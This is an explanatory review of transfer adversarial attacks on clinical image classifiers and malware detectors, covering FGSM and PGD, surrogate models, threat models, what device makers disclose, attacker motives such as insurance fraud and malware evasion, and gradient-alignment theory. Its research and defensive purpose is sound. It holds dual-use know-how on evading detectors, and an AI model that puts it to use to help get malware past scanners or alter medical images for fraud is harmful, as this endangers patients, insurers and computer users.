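# Transfer attacks on medical and malware classifiers: laboratory threat models and deployed systems

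## What a transfer attack is and what the attacker is assumed to know

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In medicine, the input may be a photograph of a retina and the labels "refer to a specialist" and "do not refer". In computer security, the input may be a file and the labels "malicious" and "benign". An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes such an input without access to the inside of the target classifier, called the victim model. The attacker builds a stand-in, called the surrogate model, alters an input so that the surrogate mislabels it, and then uses that input on the victim.

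The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls all attacks that alter the input of a finished model evasion attacks, and traces them to work published in 1988 and to demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) discussed why an example made for one model often fools other models, even those with a different design or no training examples in common, which still puzzled researchers. Transfer attacks rely on this property. It is harder to say how far it holds for an attacker who knows little about the victim model, because most laboratory attackers know a great deal.

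### How an attacker computes the change

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs labelled examples through the formula and measures the error with a loss function, which is large when the output is far from the correct label. The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss.

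An attacker uses the same calculation the other way round. The parameters stay fixed, the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input, and the input moves in the direction that raises the loss. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

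Here $x$ is the original input as a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one slope for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. FGSM moves practically every pixel up or down by the full $\epsilon$.

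A tiny $\epsilon$ can be enough because the changes add up. In a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results, changing each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the right direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is about 150,000. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large network's label for a photograph with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

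Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{t}$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker allows, here all those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ to that limit. If a pixel starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 8$, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it usually finds a more damaging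 change than FGSM for the same $\epsilon$.

Perturbation budgets can't be compared directly between studies that scale pixel values differently. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, a study of three kinds of medical image, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) chose $\epsilon = 0.02$ for pixel values between −1 and 1 because larger changes became visible in some images. This budget is one per cent of the range, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. Work on ordinary photographs commonly uses 16/255, which is more than six times as large. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) contains evidence that tests at this setting, in which any wrong label counts as a success, can overstate how well attacks transfer.

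### From surrogate to victim

Both formulas require $\theta$, which someone outside a hospital or an antivirus company does not have. A transfer attack avoids this requirement in four steps. First, the attacker collects data that resemble what the victim model handles, such as a public set of retinal photographs with diagnoses. Second, the attacker trains a surrogate model for the same task on these data, or downloads one that is already trained. Third, the attacker runs FGSM, PGD or a related method on the surrogate, using the surrogate's parameters in place of $\theta$. Fourth, the attacker sends the altered input to the victim model.

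An attack that succeeds against the surrogate in the third step may still fail against the target in the fourth. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 1,000 photographs, altered using the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. After ten small steps of iterated FGSM, a close relative of PGD, 99.6% of the photographs fooled ResNet-50, 36.5% fooled a second network, VGG-16, and 7.5% fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. With one-step FGSM, only 49.2% fooled ResNet-50, but 54.6% fooled VGG-16 and 11.9% fooled the vision transformer. The ten-step method had apparently fitted the changes to peculiarities of ResNet-50. Much of the research on transfer attacks consists of methods to prevent this.

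### Three kinds of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can therefore apply the formulas directly, without a surrogate.

In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model and uses the answers to improve the next attempt. Some systems return a score for each label, from which the attacker can estimate the gradient. Others return only the label, which makes the attack harder but still possible. According to NIST, recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Queries can also help with a transfer attack, because the attacker can use the victim's answers to label the surrogate's training data. The attacker then learns something about the victim's training data without seeing them. An early paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), describes attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

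In the no-query setting, the attacker sees no output from the victim model before the real attempt. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, calls this the most challenging setting. Its example is an attacker who wants to get a malicious file past a victim's malware classifier but cannot query it. A pure transfer attack is the natural choice here because its first three steps don't involve the victim.

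Many papers use the label "black-box" for both attacks that query the target and attacks that don't, and some call the no-query setting "no-box". The difference matters in practice because an attacker who gets only one attempt must have a good surrogate beforehand, whereas a thousand attempts without penalty would let them correct a poor one.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say every paper on defences should include one, because without it nobody can tell which experiment would show that the defence fails.

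The attacker's goal may be untargeted (any wrong label will do) or targeted (the attacker wants one particular wrong label). These goals are the same for a classifier with only two labels, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out. The direction of the error can still matter. A malware author wants a malicious file to pass as benign and gains nothing from the reverse. Someone committing insurance fraud might want a healthy scan to be classified as diseased.

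For images, the budget $\epsilon$ usually limits what the attacker can do. This limit makes little sense for software, where changing one byte can break a program and a large addition may do no harm. Carlini and colleagues note that what matters for malware is that the program keeps its malicious behaviour. Malware research therefore distinguishes feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks. A feature-space attack changes only the numbers that describe a file, so it gives the attacker no file to send. A problem-space attack produces a real file that still does what it did before.

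An attacker may or may not know the victim's parameters, its architecture (the layout of the network), its training examples, its list of labels, and how its owner prepares inputs. For clinical images, Bortsova and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to cause any misclassification, can make subtle changes to the input after training, and cannot query the victim. They vary what the attacker knows about the architecture, the training data and the starting values of the parameters. Knowledge of the data can be described by data overlap, the share of training examples that surrogate and victim have in common, and class overlap, the share of output labels they have in common.

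### The usual laboratory assumption

In most transfer studies, the surrogate and victim are trained on the same examples with the same labels. They differ only in architecture or in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Mądry and colleagues describe the transfer attacker as someone who lacks direct access to the victim but has the training data and a rough idea of the architecture.

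One of their experiments illustrates how close such a surrogate is to the victim. They trained the victim, a network for CIFAR-10 (a public set of small photographs in ten classes), on attacked images so that it would resist attack. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. A seven-step white-box PGD attack reduced that to 50.0%. The same attack computed on an independently trained copy of the network reduced it to 64.2%, so a different random start alone made the attack about 14 points less effective. When the copy was trained only on unaltered images, the victim's accuracy was still 86.0%. In all three cases the attacker had the victim's training set.

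Clinical research adopted the same design. Bortsova and colleagues reviewed earlier transfer attacks on medical image models and found that all of them had trained the surrogate and victim on the same data. Among the attacks that Suya and colleagues classified, the most studied setting was one where the attacker cannot query the victim but has data from the same distribution as the victim's. This assumption is weaker than complete data overlap, since two sets of scans from one hospital can come from the same distribution without sharing a patient, but it is still generous to the attacker. Suya and colleagues think a real attacker is more likely to have plenty of somewhat similar data from elsewhere, and they found no attack in the literature designed for that case. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021), Richards, Nguyen and colleagues called the shared-data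 assumption unrealistic in fields including medicine and malware, and ran experiments without it.

Researchers had sensible reasons to adopt it. Anyone can download finished models for public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and nearly all of these models were trained on the same images. A common benchmark also makes results comparable, and it let Wang and colleagues test more than a hundred attack methods under the same conditions.

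The third reason is caution. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The white-box attack became the most common test of a defence for the same reason. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of robustness. An attacker who has the training data but not the parameters is a milder version of this worst case. Carlini and colleagues let a defender rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it through queries. A hospital can't easily replace its archive of patient scans, so it would be unwise to count on the archive's secrecy as a defence. But the worst case gives little idea of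 how often an outsider with different scans and different labels would succeed.

### How studies measure success

An attack success rate is meaningful only under a stated threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, warns against comparing rates directly across threat models. Studies of transfer attacks are also hard to compare because they do not all measure the same thing.

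In a hypothetical test, a victim model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack makes it wrong on 300 of those 800, and it stays wrong on the 200 it had already mislabelled. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of altered inputs that receive a wrong label, which gives 50%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* counts only inputs that every model in the test labelled correctly before the attack. If the surrogate was also right on those 800, the rate is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. Richards and colleagues subtract the victim's accuracy under attack from its accuracy before, which gives a fall of 30 percentage points. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the accuracy that remains, here 50%, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

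The first definition can mislead badly when the victim is a poor classifier. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) uses it for medical images, but the models in that study were trained on ImageNet photographs and not on the medical data. Such models would get many images wrong without any attack, and each of those errors can count as a successful attack.

Clinical studies often report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Many diagnostic models return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The curve plots the share of diseased cases the model catches against the share of healthy cases it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking,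 and 0.5 is no better than chance. A successful attack can push the AUC below 0.5, meaning that healthy cases tend to score higher than diseased ones. Bortsova and colleagues measure the victim model's AUC under attack, which does not give the number of patients who would receive a wrong result, because that depends on the clinic's threshold. If an attack lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but some diseased patients would fall below the referral threshold.

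For malware, the natural measure is the share of malicious files that the detector misses after the attack. This measure excludes benign files, and it again depends on a threshold, which the vendor has to set high enough to avoid constant false alarms. A detector with a high threshold also misses some unaltered malware, so readers need the miss rate from before the attack as well. A fall of 0.3 in AUC, a fall of 30 points in accuracy and a miss rate of 30% are therefore different results, and readers cannot convert one into another from the published percentages alone.

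## What attackers can learn about clinical and malware classifiers

How closely a surrogate model resembles the victim model depends on what the attacker can find out about the victim, which varies widely between attackers in both medicine and malware detection. A hospital's billing office can find out much more than a patient can, and a malware author can often buy the product they want to evade.

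### Who would attack a medical classifier

Samuel Finlayson, then training as a doctor and researcher at Harvard and MIT, expected trouble with medical AI to come from billing. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), explaining why he thought attackers were unlikely to alter scans to harm patients, though this is possible in principle.

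In the United States, a hospital or doctor sends the insurer a code for each diagnosis and treatment, and the insurer pays according to the codes. Some providers submit codes for more expensive services than they performed, a practice called upcoding, and insurers use software to catch them. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in the journal Science, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue that providers could later turn to altered images to get around insurers' checks. They imagine an insurer that pays for mole removal only after running a photograph of the mole through a melanoma classifier. A dishonest clinic might begin by sending photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked that each photograph showed the right patient, the clinic could photograph that patient's harmless mole and add a perturbation to the image that makes the classifier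 call the mole malignant.

Such a check is feasible. According to Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, and a small perturbation does not change the identifying features. But altering images therefore becomes worth the effort only once insurers rely on image classifiers and have blocked easier kinds of fraud. When the Science article appeared, nobody had found such an attack in health care.

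The Science article describes US medical fraud as a $250 billion industry, and Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error together consume 6.19% of health spending worldwide. These figures are evidence only of a motive to attack image classifiers, because fraud reached this scale without any such attack.

Other insiders have different reasons to manipulate a classifier. If a regulator let an algorithm measure the outcome of a drug trial, the company running the trial could add perturbations to the images taken after treatment. A doctor could choose particular phrases or billing codes to get an opioid prescription past an insurer's risk score, perhaps out of concern for a patient in pain. Insurers also have a motive, because they pay out less when a classifier finds less disease.

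Insiders also learn from an insurer's decisions. Each claim a provider submits is in effect a slow query that returns only a label, approved or rejected. Doctors already share what they learn this way. Finlayson and colleagues found that the Endocrine Society, a professional body, recommended on its website not billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested codes for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. A billing office that submitted altered images could learn in the same way over hundreds of claims, although each rejection might attract an auditor. The no-query setting therefore describes this attacker poorly. It is even less accurate for a hospital that has bought the same diagnostic product as the insurer, since the hospital can run its own copy on as many images as it likes.

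Outsiders know less about the target classifier. Bortsova and colleagues expect most of them to get in by breaching the hospital's network. An attacker who did this could insert altered scans and might also find the image archive, which would help them train a much better surrogate.

### A hospital model that grades pain

Richards and colleagues give the example of an outsider who attacks a hospital's model without breaching its systems. The hospital uses the model to recognise types and levels of pain from patients' faces, which helps staff decide whom to treat first. A patient who wants opioids, to use or resell, would like the model to report more pain than they feel. The hospital doesn't let outsiders query the model, so the patient can't test an attack on it. The patient could still collect pictures of faces and build a surrogate model, but medicine has many competing definitions and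 scales of pain, and the patient probably would not know which labels the hospital had chosen.

Suppose the hospital's model has five labels: no pain, mild pain, moderate pain, severe acute pain and severe chronic pain. The patient trains a surrogate on faces graded from 0 to 10. The top grades correspond roughly to the hospital's two severe labels, but they don't distinguish acute from chronic pain, so the surrogate can't either. A perturbation that moves a face from 4 to 7 on the surrogate's scale may leave the hospital's label at "moderate pain".

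Richards and colleagues turn cases like this into a strict no-query threat model. The attacker gets no response from the victim model, even indirectly, and knows neither its training data nor its exact labels. The attacker has only one chance, because a failed attack alerts the defender, and the attack must reach some minimum success rate to be worth launching. One assumption favors the attacker, which is that the surrogate and victim have the same architecture. They consider this reasonable because so many developers start from the same few networks.

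The pain example fits the threat model's assumptions about the attacker's knowledge well, but its other assumptions less well. The threat model lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, but a patient in a waiting room doesn't control the hospital's camera and could make such a change only if the hospital accepted pictures that patients had taken themselves. The attack is also untargeted, so it could lower the patient's grade when the patient needs a higher one. A patient who leaves without opioids learns only a little about the classifier, because a doctor's judgement probably affected the decision. A patient who can grimace convincingly also has little need for a surrogate model.

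### Private images, scanners and diagnoses

Hospitals have to protect their patients' privacy, and companies have paid experts to label their images, so both have reason to keep their data private. Richards and colleagues observe that many companies discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has access to a particular hospital's model and data. They reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers and found only five that tested a more realistic attacker. Even that category includes attackers who have the victim's data set but not its model's parameters.

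An attacker with similar scans still has to guess how the hospital prepares them. A digital X-ray may measure more than 2,000 pixels on each side and record thousands of shades of grey, while many networks accept only 224 by 224 pixels, so software first crops and shrinks the image and rescales its brightness. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel part of the perturbation if the attacker planned for a different resizing method. Bortsova and colleagues point out that most transfer studies use the same preprocessing for surrogate and victim, so those studies avoid this difficulty.

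Medical images are in some ways easier to attack than ordinary photographs, because radiographers position patients and set the exposure according to fixed protocols. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that a perturbation for a medical image therefore doesn't have to survive the changes of angle and lighting that an attack on a self-driving car does.

The labels are less uniform than the images. A photograph in ImageNet usually has one main subject, whereas a chest X-ray can show several diseases of equal importance. Radiologists also disagree about what they see, and CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays, has a separate value for "uncertain". Ghamizi and colleagues cite evidence that two models built for the same task from different data sets differ in the diagnosis they rate most probable. A surrogate and a victim can therefore share a label such as "pneumonia" but have different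 decision boundaries for it. Specialists who can't agree on the true diagnosis will also struggle to show that somebody tampered with the image, and Finlayson and colleagues expected attackers to favour such borderline cases.

Some mismatches between public labels and a victim's classes are easy to fix. For their experiments, Finlayson and colleagues wanted a classifier that identifies patients whose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, is serious enough for referral to a specialist. Their images came from a public competition and were graded by severity, so they put grade 2 and above in one class and the rest in another. An attacker who knows the victim's threshold can do the same in minutes.

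### What device makers disclose

For a commercial product, attackers can often find the labels more easily than the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the medical devices using AI that it has authorised for sale. Each entry names the product, the company and the type of device. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 76.2% of them in radiology.

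*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) assessed the public documents for 14 healthcare products in Europe. All 14 makers specified what goes into the product and what it predicts. Only five disclosed where their training data came from, three explained how the data were annotated, and two named the imaging equipment. An attacker could therefore build a surrogate whose classes largely match a product's without knowing how much the training data overlap.

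American studies found even less about training data. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) examined 98 FDA-cleared products that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings on medical images. They searched the FDA's summaries, the makers' websites and the publications listed there. One maker gave access to its training data, and none published its instructions to annotators. For 56 products, they found no account of how the maker had established the correct answers. For 27 more, the maker referred to experts without describing their qualifications.

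*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of devices, 691 in all, cleared up to July 2023. The summaries of 368 devices gave no sample size, and makers had put no testing or validation data online for 612 (88.6%). Makers had published data for 72 of the 254 devices cleared in 2021 or later, compared with 7 of the 437 cleared earlier. Test sets are usually too small to train a good surrogate, but they show an attacker what kind of image the product handles. OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA Cleared Clinical AI or Machine Learning Devices* reports that researchers found no information on training or validation data for 12 of 24 devices for people with dementia.

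Makers disclose somewhat more about the type of model, though rarely enough to copy it. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (2026), by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, reviewed 1,016 devices. For 55.8% of them, the documents mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks, the standard type of network for images. The documents for another 28.6% used only basic AI terms, and those for 15.6% gave no detail. An attacker learns little even from the first group, because "deep learning" covers nearly every network they would consider.

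Many makers withhold details of their classifiers as intellectual property. Loganathan and colleagues want the FDA to require disclosure of the architecture, training data and performance, since doctors can't otherwise judge how reliable a product is. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep design specifications private and to avoid relying only on standard components and public data. These recommendations conflict over architecture but much less over data. A doctor mainly needs to know how many patients the data came from, who they were and where they were treated. An attacker can't train a surrogate on that description and would gain far more from the images themselves.

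### Public images and shared networks

Attackers who can't get a hospital's images can download large public collections instead. One of these, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients (*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, 2018). Finlayson and colleagues built all three of their medical classifiers from public images of chests, retinas and moles. A review cited in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) found 94 open data sets of eye images, with 507,724 images in total. Most of the sets came from Asia, North America and Europe, and a separate review of 110 sets of magnetic resonance scans found none from low- and middle-income countries. An attacker targeting a hospital in one of those countries would have to use images that match the hospital's own less closely.

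If a maker trained its product only on public images, an attacker can download the entire training set, so the usual laboratory assumption of complete data overlap becomes realistic. Bortsova and colleagues expect more products to use public data, at least in part, as public collections grow. They also note that products in clinical use may be trained on larger private collections, which an attacker cannot reproduce. Few makers disclose their sources, so an outsider usually can't tell which case applies.

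Attackers also benefit when medical models start from the same pretrained networks. Few medical projects have enough labelled images to train a large network from scratch, so developers usually take one already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on medical images. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues found that nearly all of the most successful published methods in medical imaging had begun with one of a small set of ImageNet networks. Attackers can download the same starting weights, and Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks can transfer much better when the attacker's model and the target start from the same ones. Researchers also publish finished medical models, as Bortsova and colleagues did with all of theirs.

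A surrogate for a clinical product is also likely to stay useful for a long time, because hospitals are slow to replace software. For example, Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still recorded diagnoses using a 1978 edition of the codes, although its successor dated from 1990. Regulation adds further delay, because a maker may need a new authorisation to change an authorised model substantially. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median wait of 162 days for devices authorised in 2024. Makers can avoid repeated reviews by asking the FDA to approve a plan for specified updates in advance, but only 28 of the 168 devices authorised that year (16.7%) had such a plan.

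### Malware authors and security vendors

Attackers have clear motives for evading malware detection. Criminals get programs past security products to make money, and intelligence services do it to spy. Richards and colleagues consider malware an especially good example because real opponents are trying to avoid detection.

Security vendors train their classifiers on files from customers' computers, from other vendors and from machines they set up to attract attacks. Vendors have good reason not to share these files, because a large and recent collection gives them an advantage over competitors. Outsiders can obtain malicious files fairly easily, but benign files are harder to get because copyright covers most commercial software and companies keep their internal programs private. An attacker's surrogate may therefore model malware well but do poorly on the ordinary files that the vendor's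 classifier has learned to let through.

Every vendor uses the same two basic labels, malicious and benign. Many products also assign a malicious file to a family, a group of programs with common code or a common author, but vendors name and define these families differently. Microsoft used the name WannaCrypt for the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, while Symantec used WannaCry and Trend Micro used WCRY. An attacker could match those names with a simple table, but differences in definition are harder to handle, as when one vendor splits a group of files that another treats as a single family. Richards and colleagues describe the label sets of antivirus products as wildly different, and vendors keep changing them as new families appear.

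How much an attacker needs to know about a malware classifier's classes depends on the attacker's goal. A malware author who wants a file to pass as benign needs only the labels "malicious" and "benign", which the attacker's own model and the target share. Family labels matter to someone who wants analysts to mistake a dangerous program for a routine one, or to blame a different group for it. Richards and colleagues' argument about unknown classes therefore applies much better to family classifiers than to the decision to block a file, although their argument about unknown data applies to both.

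Malware authors can also practise their attacks, which few patients can do. Anyone can buy a consumer antivirus product, install it and see which files it blocks. Services such as VirusTotal check a file with dozens of products at once, but they share files with the vendors, so a malware author who tests a new file there reveals it to them. Criminals have paid for more discreet services such as Scan4You, which checked files against dozens of products without the vendors finding out. The malware authors who used it were making query attacks by hand, without a surrogate model. A US jury convicted an operator of the service in 2018.

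Attackers can't always buy the target's product and test files on it in secret. Some business products are hard for a stranger to obtain, and many products send unfamiliar files to the vendor's servers for further analysis, so a test can expose the file to the vendor. The attacker may also not know which product the target organisation runs. The no-query setting is a fair description of these cases, and the products the attacker can buy serve as surrogates for the target's product.

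Attackers also differ in how many tries they get. Richards and colleagues' attacker has one chance, which suits a spy whose target would investigate any blocked file. A criminal who sends malware to 10,000 computers might be satisfied if it ran on 2% of them. But a scanner normally classifies a file the same way on every computer, so this criminal needs victims who run different products or has to send many different files. The chance of success falls quickly once a vendor has noticed the campaign.

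Malware authors can get much the same help from public sources as medical attackers can. Security researchers run online repositories of malicious files that others can download. In 2018 the security company Endgame released EMBER, a data set of numerical descriptions of 1.1 million Windows files, together with a trained classifier. Two other companies, Sophos and ReversingLabs, released a set of about 20 million in 2020. Google has also published the model that Gmail uses to identify file types before scanning for malware.

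Malware collections become outdated much faster than sets of X-rays. Lungs look much as they did ten years ago, but malware authors rewrite their programs to escape the latest detectors, and ordinary software changes too. Because of this temporal drift, vendors constantly collect new files to train their classifiers and may send out updates every day. A surrogate trained on EMBER's files would miss years of changes that a current product has been trained on, and an attack that worked in a test last month may fail today.

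The table compares both fields with a standard image benchmark, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, as most transfer studies use it.

| | Standard image benchmark | Clinical classifier | Malware classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Surrogate and victim train on the same public images | Hospitals and makers keep most images private, but large public sets exist for common tasks | Vendors keep their collections private; outsiders can get malware easily, typical benign files less so |
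| **Labels** | Identical lists | Makers usually publish a product's purpose; exact categories and thresholds vary, and a hospital's own model may be a complete unknown | "Malicious" and "benign" everywhere; family names and definitions differ and keep changing |
| **Feedback** | None before the final test | Almost none for a patient; slow approvals and rejections for a billing office; unlimited for a hospital with its own copy | Often unlimited on a purchased copy; none if the attacker can't obtain or identify the product |
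| **Number of tries** | As many as the researcher wants, without penalty | One or a few for a patient; many for a billing office, at the risk of an audit | Many in a mass campaign; perhaps one against an alert target |
| **Limits on changes** | A fixed $\epsilon$ for every pixel | The change must survive preprocessing and escape a doctor's notice, and the attacker must be able to alter the image at all | The file must still run and do its job; a large change may be harmless |
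| **Rate of change** | None, often for years | Slow, with months or years between versions | Fast, with new files and updates every day |

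## Theory: when an attack on one model should fool another

Attackers of medical and malware classifiers usually have to train a surrogate on data that differ from the victim's, and theory can suggest which differences should matter. The theory treats an input as a point in a space with one dimension per input value, and a small change to the input as a step in some direction. An attack transfers when a step that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the victim's loss enough to change the victim's output label.

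### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect carries over. They assume that the change is small enough for the victim's loss to rise or fall in a straight line. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and $\hat{g}$ the same gradient for the surrogate. Suppose $\epsilon$ limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squared values) instead of the change to each pixel. The attacker's best step is then one of length $\epsilon$ along $\hat{g}$, and it raises the victim's loss by

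$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert} = \epsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the victim's gradient, $\lVert g \rVert$, measures how sensitive the victim is to any attack. The cosine measures gradient alignment. At 1 the transfer attack does as much damage as a white-box attack, at 0 it does none, and below 0 it makes the victim more confident in the correct label. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate that is very easy to fool gives the attacker no advantage.

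To match a white-box attack, the attacker needs $1/\cos\varphi$ times the budget, or four times as much at a cosine of 0.25. Even a low cosine is much better than chance, since two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.003 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves that changes to the input transfer perfectly from a surrogate network to a victim network that computes the same function, even if their internal representations differ.

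### An example with three input values

When $\epsilon$ limits each input value separately, as in FGSM, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each multiply three input values by weights and add a constant. The surrogate's weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the victim's are (1.5, −1, −0.5). Both give the original input a score of 0.5, and a score below zero means the classifier has been fooled. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the attacker lowers every value with a positive surrogate weight by 0.2 and raises every value with a negative one by 0.2.

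| | Effect of value 1 | Effect of value 2 | Effect of value 3 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate, attack built on surrogate** | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Victim, attack built on surrogate** | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Victim, white-box attack** | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The attack fools the surrogate but not the victim, although a white-box attack with the same budget would fool the victim. The two models' weights are well aligned, with a cosine of 0.87. Only the smallest weight has a different sign in the two models, but this reduces the attack's effect on the victim to two-thirds of the white-box effect.

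Real networks disagree in the same way. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings but different random starting weights. They agreed on whether an attack would transfer in only about 80% of cases.

### Does alignment predict transfer?

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained each victim on 5,900 images and each surrogate on up to 5,900 different images from the same distribution, without querying the victim. When the surrogate's and victim's gradients were better aligned, the transfer attack came closer to the error rate caused by a white-box attack. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the attacker's images worked about as well as those trained on all of them. The main findings also held for Android malware, where they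 measured the share of malicious apps that passed as legitimate when the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

An attacker in the no-query setting can't use the formula directly, because the cosine depends on the victim's gradient. Demontis and colleagues recommend simple surrogates, whose loss varies less between training sets. This advice doesn't always hold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that light adversarial training improves a surrogate, while heavy adversarial training makes it worse. Both make the loss smoother, but heavy training also makes the surrogate's gradients less aligned with those of an ordinary victim.

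### Nearby decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of points at which a classifier changes its label. In the three-weight example, the attack reaches the surrogate's boundary at $\epsilon = 0.14$ and the victim's at $\epsilon = 0.25$. An attack with a budget between these values fools only the surrogate, and one with a budget above 0.25 fools both models.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured such gaps for three kinds of classifier, using handwritten digits and Android apps. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the original input was to either, so an attacker who goes somewhat past the surrogate's boundary will usually cross the victim's too. Adversarial training of the victim widened the average gap for digits from 0.32 to 0.63, but the surrogate's boundary was only 1.64 from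 the original input, and the attack could move the input by as much as 5.

That budget is large. A change of length 5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit image, moves each pixel by about 18% of its range. Bortsova and colleagues allowed 1% for clinical images, which leaves an attacker much less room to overshoot.

A larger budget also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. If an attack needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest loss increase that its budget allows, up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions will each achieve it. An attack that needs half the largest increase therefore has up to four. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per digit on one simple network, of which 25 also fooled a second network. When they used two convolutional networks, they found an average of 15 directions on the first, of which 2 also fooled the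 second.

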